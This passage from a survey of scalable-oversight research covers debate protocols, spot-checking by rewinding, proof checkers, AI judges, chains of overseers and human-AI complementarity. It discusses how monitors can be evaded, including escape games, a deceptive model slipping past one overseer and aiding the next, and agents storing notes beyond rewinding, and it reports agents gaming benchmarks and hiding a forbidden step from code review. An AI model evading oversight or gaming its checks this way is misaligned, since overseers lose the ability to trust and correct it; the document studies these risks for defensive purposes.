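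Writing everything out takes a lot of work, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she says Bob has put too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She scores only if she is right about the direction of his error, and a human judgment settles the last round.

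Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice bets that one of these estimates is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so her average gain is zero. Bob can also say that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which, so his estimates agree with his view that the main claim is false. Alice therefore no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from everyone.

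In general, Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not enormously more if each claim splits into only a few parts. The bound contains the factor 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing that strategy can't be run in practice because each step requires the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy another way. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so an individual debate can still go wrong.

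An honest prover with a delicate argument can lose, because Bob can defeat a true claim by slightly underrating many subclaims. The proof that honesty wins therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ, the largest factor by which such errors can grow. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the majority would stand even if a sixth of all the studies had critical flaws, and ρ is 4. But if a conclusion fails whenever any one of *q* subclaims fails, ρ equals *q* and the method no longer saves work compared with checking everything. The judge rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. The honest prover must also know the answer to every subclaim.

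### Questioning a single helper

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems with the right incentives, at least one of which is truthful. The last requirement is the most troubling, because people need oversight most when they don't know whether any system is truthful. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a judge who asks random questions can check answers to any PSPACE problem with one untrusted prover. That result does not hold when the task depends on a black box, such as human judgment, whose workings nobody can write down as mathematics.

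No protocol lets a weak judge check a strong system on every task. If the final answer changes whenever a single human judgment changes, the judge has to check every judgment. Chen and colleagues therefore consider robust tasks, in which the answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. To defend a false answer, the prover must misreport more than that fraction, and spot checks will probably catch it. If the fraction is 1 per cent, 300 random checks have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a false report.

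The prover must not be able to adapt its reports to the checks. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses an overseer's ability to save an AI system's state and restore it later. The overseer asks one question, rewinds the system to the saved state and asks another, so the system answers each question with no record of the others. Barnes and Christiano had similarly used saved copies of debaters to stop the debaters from changing what they meant by an earlier statement.

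In a test with a simple image classifier in place of the human judge, Guan and colleagues checked computations that used up to 67 million of the classifier's judgments. The overseer needed a median of about 76 judgments. Even without counting a one-time preparation step, the overseer ran faster than the full computation only when that computation used about seven million judgments or more. The guarantee also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the overseer does not rewind, as an AI agent with access to files or the internet often can.

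Guan and colleagues' method needs no cryptography, unlike the most efficient of Chen and colleagues' protocols for robust tasks. Guan's team considers this an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions, and AI is bringing those assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite recent AI-discovered results that challenge the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve.

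Many safety questions are not robust, because the answer can depend on a single message among millions. Spot checks will probably miss that message, and a prover-estimator debate saves no work on a claim that one exception would refute. For these questions, an overseer still needs a helper that searches everything and truthfully reports what it finds.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Most of these proofs treat the checker as a program that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption and study one person who questions one language model about a fixed claim. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*, then a false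 claim passes the check in practice with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

These bounds multiply from one check to the next, and the person accepts the claim when the product falls to a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. The limit holds whatever answers the model gives, regardless of its training or goals. But a true claim must also pass every check, so the model must usually give adequate answers and the person must keep avoiding mistakes.

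One of their examples is a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts by testing requirements at random. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and the organiser performs 99 per cent of checks correctly. Reducing the chance of accepting this schedule to the 5 per cent limit then takes 302 random checks, about three times as many as going through the list once. With that many checks, a schedule without conflicts is guaranteed only about a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, even if the model always answers well.

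Small checks work much better when each has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices. In their model, someone who does the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8 per cent of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2 per cent. A random test takes less effort and detects a wrong product at least half the time. Five of these tests reduce the risk to 3.3 per cent and still accept a correct product at least 91 per cent of the time. These numbers depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication is assumed to be half as difficult, its risk also falls below 5 per cent. Anyone who applies the method also has to show that *c* holds when a model words its answers to cause mistakes.

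### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean is an amplifier that is a conventional program, not an AI. The prover writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows by fixed rules, so the result does not depend on the prover's honesty. Lean comes close to meeting all three conditions for a non-circular amplifier, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Lean does not share a language model's blind spots or cooperate with it.

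AI-written mathematics made this kind of help urgent in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code (Xena Project, November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*), which leaves roughly 400 for readers to check in other ways. Lean does not accept a proof with a sign error unless the error is in the statement of the theorem.

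Lean can save people a lot of reading. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the work exposed errors in it, most of them minor. Anyone relying on the theorem no longer has to trust the agents or those pages, but does have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

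That reading takes care, because a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express. In Lean, 3 minus 5 is 0 if both are natural numbers, so a theorem that contains a subtraction may not mean what its author intended. Even an accurate statement can be narrower than its reputation. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science (September 2026) explained in *Why would you ruin your career?* It does not cover a fluid with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that case in November, according to Terence Tao (November 2026) in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

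Most questions about an AI system's behaviour can't be stated formally, since nobody can yet define "harmful" in Lean. The paper on prover-estimator debate suggests using Lean to check the mathematical subclaims and having debaters argue about the rest. An error in the paper itself shows why this is attractive. The definition of stability in an earlier version caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

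Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also used Lean to check one of their main theorems about doubly-efficient debate, the one that allows human judgments to vary at random. This removes doubt about the steps of the proof, but it cannot show that a trained language model behaves like the theorem's honest debater or that a tired human rater behaves like its judge.

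## Experiments in which AI systems judge other AI systems

Experiments can show how far real models fall short of what the proofs assume. In the simplest kind, one AI system does a task and a second, the AI judge, grades the work. Researchers then compare the grades with an answer key that the judge never sees. These experiments need no human participants, so researchers can collect thousands of judgments cheaply. A weak model can also stand in for a human overseer who is less capable than the system they oversee.

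### What a judge needs to see

General-purpose AI judges typically see a user's request and a model's answer, but often not the documents the model worked from or the rules it had to follow. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, measured how much this impairs their judgment. They took seven public benchmarks (collections of test items with known answers) and changed only what the judge could see. In one condition, it saw the answer, sometimes with the question. In the other, it also saw whatever the answer had to respect, such as the article being summarized. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they repeated the central comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 and with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

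In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model found three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that read only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of how often a judge flags faulty items and how often it accepts sound ones. Guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 factual claims from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source therefore improved scores far more than using the most expensive judge, whose greater ability made almost no difference.

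An AI judge without the source may still catch most errors, but only by flagging nearly everything. On a set of news summaries, a judge that had not read the article flagged 93 per cent of the wrong sentences and 80 per cent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31 per cent of the correct sentences but missed slightly more of the wrong ones. A judge without the article is nearly useless to a human overseer who is short of time, because the overseer still has to review almost every sentence.

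Kumar and colleagues explain these results with the distinction between error-controlled regulators, which sense a disturbance only through its effects, and cause-controlled ones, which sense it directly. They class a judge that sees only the answer as error-controlled. If the three passages about the house had contained nothing about cost, the same reply from the model would have been correct. A judge that reads only the reply has the same evidence in both cases, so it can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is. Ashby's terms fit only loosely, since even a judge with the source reacts only after the answer is finished. A judge without the source is perhaps more like a thermostat with no target temperature.

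Giving a judge more material can make its judgments worse. When the judge of news summaries received a correct human-written summary instead of the article, it scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 it scored with neither. With both the article and the human summary it scored 0.618, compared with 0.769 with the article alone. The judge apparently treated the human summary as the standard and objected to true sentences that the summary left out. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer helped. An unrelated document of the right length raised the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

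The judge also needed surprisingly little of the source, as long as it had the right sentences. In tests on question answering, the three source sentences closest to each claim made up 11 per cent of the source. Given only these, the judge found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the whole source, though it raised somewhat more false alarms. This agrees with the relaxed form of Ashby's law, in which a regulator has to distinguish only the differences that affect the outcome. However, someone or something still has to pick out the right sentences. The judge seemed unable to do this in long documents, where having the full text raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

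A judge can also be simpler than a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built one from a small program that only tests whether one statement follows from another. On answers that stayed close to their sources, it found as many errors as Gemini with a quarter fewer false alarms. But on paraphrases, it wrongly flagged 92 per cent of the correct summaries.

### Acting on a judge's reports

Many systems automatically revise their work in response to a judge's complaints, so a bad judge can cause new errors as well as miss existing ones. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge's report to the model that had written the answer, let it revise once, and scored the revision without a judge. The first column of the table covers 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length or format. For these responses, the judge without the material saw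 only the response, not the request or the requirements.

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision (starting point) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Errors reported from the answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

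On the requirements, revising with reports from the judge that could not see the task did much more harm than revising without a judge. With the reports, the models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that they had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a requirement that the response satisfied. The other 146 were side effects of changes made elsewhere. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the cycle on 300 of the responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85 per cent to 73, then 71, then 68.

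Few companies would hide the whole task from a judge, but many might show it the user's request and leave out rules stated elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the same 300 responses by removing the requirements from the request the judge saw. One round of feedback then lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points, compared with 12 when the judge saw only the response.

Judges that could see the task were not always useful. Gemini with full information did barely better than a bare instruction to revise on the first task, and it made the arithmetic results slightly worse than before. Claude Haiku 4.5 with the same information improved the results on all three tasks. The arithmetic test also showed that asking for a revision can do harm. A model can check its work against a written instruction, but it has nothing new to consult when it revises a finished calculation.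 When told only to revise, the one model in the arithmetic test turned 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones.

Ashby's theory inspired these experiments but predicted their results poorly. Kumar and colleagues recorded 83 predictions in advance and tested 81. Fifty were in the expected direction, but only 32 reached the researchers' preset threshold, and most of the quantitative predictions from the theory failed. Four of these used measures of information, such as the variety of possible answers, to predict results on individual items. Their correlations were between −0.10 and 0.02, below the thresholds of 0.15 to 0.30. The amount of information in a judge's report also did not predict how much the report helped. The answer key's lists of failed requirements contained fewer distinct messages than any judge's lists, but they helped most because everything on them was true. A regulator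 with enough variety can still use it badly, because the law of requisite variety only limits what a regulator can achieve.

### Judges weaker than the systems they judge

In those feedback experiments, the judge was a stronger model than the ones it corrected, whereas weaker judges have to oversee the most capable systems.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) reports an early test of this, in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. It compares debate with having the judge answer alone and with having the judge question a single adviser, which argued for a right or wrong answer at random. Judges did better with debate than with the single adviser on every kind of task. But debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed on tasks such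 as mathematics and coding, where judge and debaters had the same information. Debate seems to have helped mostly by passing on information, much as the source document did in the Hosho experiments, and less by making up for a judge's lack of ability.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the result changes as the capability gap widens. They set up contests between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it, had many models play both parts, and turned the results into Elo ratings. These ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts who will win:

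P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₛ − *E*ₒ) / 400))

Here *E*ₛ is the system's rating and *E*ₒ is the overseer's. If the ratings are equal, each has an even chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one contest in 11.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an evader, then compared both with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at any one game to pass through three stages as general ability increases. At first, a model is too weak to understand the game, and slightly more general ability doesn't help. Above some threshold, its skill rises in a straight line with general ability, until it plays perfectly and cannot improve. They found all three stages in a simple counting game.

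The four main games were a party game about finding a hidden traitor, a debate, a search for flaws planted in computer code, and a role-played escape from a company's control. The slopes of the lines matter most because they show which side benefits when models become more capable. In the debate and the escape game, more capable models were better overseers but no better at evading oversight. In the party game, they were better at both, but improved faster as overseers.

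In the code game, by contrast, extra ability helped the models that planted flaws more than those that looked for them. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the stronger models more often wrote a flaw that worked, but were not better at hiding it. Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees. This comes close to requiring that checking a task be easier than doing it.

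### Chains of overseers

If a model can't oversee one that is far more capable, it might oversee one that is slightly more capable, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The whole chain works only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link:

P(chain succeeds) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If the first overseer is 400 points below the final system, and neither side has an advantage when they are equally able, it wins 9 per cent of the time when it oversees that system directly. Adding one model in between lowers the chance of success. Each overseer is then only 200 points behind and wins 24 per cent of the time, but both must win, which happens in under 6 per cent of cases.

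The result changes if the game favours overseers. With a gap of 800 points and an advantage of 600 points for the overseer, a single step succeeds 24 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into four steps, each overseer is 200 points below the system it watches, so its net advantage is 400 points and it wins 91 per cent of the time. All four steps succeed 68 per cent of the time. Nested oversight can therefore help only if overseers already have an advantage.

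Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how often the best chain would succeed in each game across a gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for debates, 13.5 per cent for party games, 10.0 per cent for code checks and 9.4 per cent for escapes. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

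Even these estimates depend on favourable assumptions about each link. One is that when an overseer wins, the stronger model becomes fit to oversee the next. But winning a game means only that the overseer caught an attempt at deception. A developer would still have to remove whatever caused the attempt, and the experiments tested only single contests, not this further step. A failure could also go unnoticed. If a deceptive model gets past the second overseer, it becomes the third, and it might then help the next model instead of checking it. The formula correctly counts such a chain as a failure, but the developers would believe that every link had succeeded.

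The formula treats the links as independent, though they may fail for a common reason. If the decisive evidence never reaches any overseer, for example, every link fails and adding more doesn't help. The estimates also assume that the lines stay straight, that developers have a model of the right strength for each link, and that the first model in the chain is trustworthy. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to behave deceptively rather than training them to, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The method for estimating the odds is probably more useful than the estimates themselves.

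Even a small failure rate matters when a chain has to succeed again for each new system. If the chain fails 1 per cent of the time, it is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 repetitions.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one. GPT-4 was trained on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included. It did better than its teacher on language tasks, so it had not simply learned to imitate it. It closed about half the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers, and more when the training encouraged it to trust its own confident judgments. The gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how developers train models to behave well.

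The weak teacher's mistakes in this experiment were unintentional, and the strong student had no incentive to resist training. Burns and colleagues also warned that human errors might be easier for a future model to imitate than a much smaller model's errors were for GPT-4. Later research, including the work on chains, has added systems that work against their overseers.

### A limit on the rate of harm

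Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also assume an agent that may be stronger than its overseers and may have bad aims. But they don't ask the overseers to win an argument or find a flaw. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score *U*. One option is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. Several weak overseers then score the same options. An action's penalty Δ is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback, and the system takes the action with the highest value of

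*U* − λΔ

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. After each step, a person or an automated system scores the action's harm from 0 to 1, and λ changes by η(harm − α), where α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one fully harmful action.

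Adding up these changes over *T* steps gives

average harm = α + (λ_final − λ_start) / (η*T*)

Once λ is high enough, the agent always takes the fallback. If the fallback is harmless, λ then stops rising, so as the steps accumulate, the last term can't stay above zero and the average settles at or below α. The guarantee does not depend on the agent's goals or the order in which situations arise. In tests on software repair, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was set up to misbehave. In a set of text-based games, the method greatly reduced unethical actions without lowering the score much. In both settings, the rates of harm were close to the chosen targets.

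With this method, poor overseers mostly make the agent less useful, because their objections push it towards doing nothing. But if every overseer scores a harmful action exactly like the fallback, the penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop the agent from taking it. The method also needs a reliable report of harm after each step, so it replaces the problem of checking plans with that of checking results. An average of 5 per cent is also not reassuring if a single action can do irreparable damage.

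### When there is no answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could score the judges because the right answer was known. A person had labelled the errors, a program could check the requirements, or the researchers had planted the flaw themselves. Many oversight decisions have no known right answer, including decisions about which research would make AI safer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI systems can make such decisions by asking them which of two proposals for safety research is better.

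Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. There was no answer key, so ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Among revised preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence, the figure was 68 per cent.

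The benchmark keeps only clear cases, in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It also limits each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83 per cent.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs. The test had so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance, and the lowest was about 41 per cent. These models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at general tasks when the test came out.

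Some of the failures had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore think future models could close the gap.

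The models tested were released between about October 2025 and August 2026. General capability grew quickly over those months, but the later models mostly stayed near chance too, so this kind of judgment does not seem to improve automatically with general capability. The models may also have good reasons to disagree with the experts. The benchmark records which proposals experts preferred, and nobody has carried out the research to see which would have been more useful.

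*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares rankings of research proposals by AI judges and by people, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Against the average of a panel, a single human reviewer reached 0.57 and the best AI judge reached 0.42. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's but put the proposals in the wrong order.

Training AI judges on experts' choices may help. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models trained on scientists' preferences predicted held-out choices between two ideas 62 to 69 per cent of the time. As a rough comparison, reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61 per cent of the time. A judge trained this way learns experts' preferences, including their mistaken ones.

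The lack of an answer key matters most when people use AI judges to decide which system is best. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had GPT-6 Astra judge the 135 resulting papers. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems being compared, and it came first. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in about two-thirds of cases.

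AI systems do much better when their success can be tested. A team from Anthropic and elsewhere tried this on safety research in the month TASTE came out. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These behaviours included deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

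Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent the trained model to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agent then used the result to choose its next attempt. The program disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark for each problem was hidden from them entirely.

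The leading method improved the hidden benchmark score for all ten problems. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not improve their results.

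Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found cheating by the agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated review of their code. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, did that review, so it might have overlooked tricks that another model would have caught. To protect the hidden benchmark, the researchers instead had the operating system block the agents' access to the data.

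A system can score well on the benchmarks and still have a problem they don't measure, just as Ashby's Homeostat stopped at any setting that passed its test. Anthropic acknowledges that such evaluations are only proxies for bad behaviour in the real world, and that the study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The two August studies concern different parts of research. People chose the ten problems and the benchmarks that defined success, and the agents searched for methods. TASTE measures something closer to deciding which problems deserve the effort, which AI companies do not seem to have delegated to agents. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

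## Experiments in which people oversee AI with AI help

How much an AI's advice helps a human overseer depends on what the person does with it. Since 2022, researchers have given people an AI's critiques, arguments or suggested answers and compared their judgments with those of people who worked alone. The help has often made people more accurate, but it has not always made them better at catching the AI's mistakes, the main reason to have human overseers.

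### Critiques and debates

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. People found it 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of those summaries judged about the same share of the criticisms to be valid in both cases (71 per cent with help and 73 per cent without), so the help did not just lead people to criticise more.

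Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, mostly on programs where paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs. CriticGPT caught many more such bugs than contractors who reviewed code without help, although these contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with errors that a model had made itself, people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

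Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's own. They mainly helped by deleting some of the nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints in its reviews. McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for second reviewers without critiques. Some of this difference is probably due to selection, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

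The main measurements in both studies concern errors that somebody already knew about. People had planted the hidden flaws and most of the bugs, and a reviewer had caught the other bugs. The results therefore provide little evidence about mistakes that an AI makes, fails to notice and then defends to the person checking it.

Other researchers had people judge debates, the method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) mainly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debate helped the judges, and Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But only the debaters had the story, so debate may have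 helped mostly by giving the judges information, as it did for the AI judges that Kenton and colleagues tested. Later experiments have used more realistic tasks and separately counted the cases in which the AI was wrong.

### People and AI systems make different mistakes

The most detailed of these experiments is in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Complementarity means that people and an AI together do better than either could alone. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them close to real oversight work. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an agent had secretly done something harmful during an office task.

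Shi and colleagues hired 416 people through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. For each item, three people answered alone, three answered with one kind of AI help and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgments. Each group of three formed a committee, and the most common answer in the group counted as the committee's answer. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same items by themselves.

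Unaided committees were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent, but often on different items. Only the committee was right on 12.7 per cent of the items, and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have scored 78.0 per cent.

People also complemented each model better than the other model did. Errors were less correlated between a committee of people and a model (φ = 0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (φ = 0.60), and two judges that err on the same items can correct each other less often. The committees were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did.

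Some of these corrections mattered for safety. Among the more explicit household tasks, committees rightly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rightly refused only two that committees accepted. But committees were also overcautious more often, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one safe task that they accepted. In another set of items, Sonnet wrongly labeled 31 of a trading agent's honest reports as deceptive, and the committees judged these correctly.

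### How help can raise accuracy and weaken oversight

In one kind of help, Sonnet produced its three most likely answers with a short reason for each, and the rater picked one or gave another. Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence in them so that raters would not simply pick the one Sonnet ranked highest.

The other kind divided the task. Gemini wrote out the goal, split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times to measure the consistency of its answers. It filled in the high-confidence answers, which the rater could change, and left the others blank. It then either split the unresolved parts again or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

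Average accuracy changed little: committees scored 62.5 per cent without AI help, 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, the candidate answers lowered committees' accuracy from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, and on items that Gemini got wrong, the subtasks lowered it from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The averages hid most of these losses because, on items that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidate answers and 11.5 points with the subtasks.

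The figures for subtask help, scaled to 100 items and rounded, show how this happens. Gemini gets about 63 items right and 37 wrong. The last row adds a hypothetical committee that always copies Gemini's answer.

| | Correct where Gemini is right (of 63) | Correct where Gemini is wrong (of 37) | All correct answers (of 100) | Items that the committee or Gemini gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee alone | 49 | 13 | 62 | 76 |
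| Committee with subtask help | 57 | 8 | 65 | 71 |
| Committee that copies Gemini | 63 | 0 | 63 | 63 |

With help, the committee gains eight correct answers where Gemini is right and loses five where Gemini is wrong, for a net gain of three. A company that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the help works. It would also prefer the committee that copies Gemini to the one that thinks for itself, even though the copying committee never corrects Gemini's mistakes.

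Whether the trade-off is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the committee makes the final decision, the help prevents eight cases in which people would have wrongly overruled Gemini, but causes five in which they miss a real error. The help therefore does more harm than good if a missed error is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a wrongful objection. For an agent that might delete a database, the ratio is surely far higher. Committees correctly judged 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans for household robots without help, 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with subtasks.

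This result bears on whether amplification is circular. One condition for a sound amplifier was that it should not fail in the same ways as the system it watches. Here the model that gave the advice was also the model whose errors people needed to catch. The committee alone had been a fairly independent check, but the advice made its errors more like the model's.

### Why raters followed wrong advice

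Offering people alternative answers did little to protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on questions about deception and 16 per cent of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so perhaps the reasons it gave for the wrong answer were more convincing.

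In one example, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and then told its manager that it had taken the tips into account. According to the answer key, this report was not deceptive, and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included both answers and an argument that the agent was trying to hide the real reason for the trade. All three raters who saw these suggestions answered that the report was deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

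Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave people little to do. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the subtask answers, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it left none blank. In another case, raters had to choose between two replies to a user who was worried about the effect of streaming on art. Gemini's subtasks were to judge which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and it filled in its own choice for both. The subtasks looked like careful analysis but mostly repeated one opinion, and all three raters accepted it and chose the wrong reply.

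### Choosing between the person and the AI

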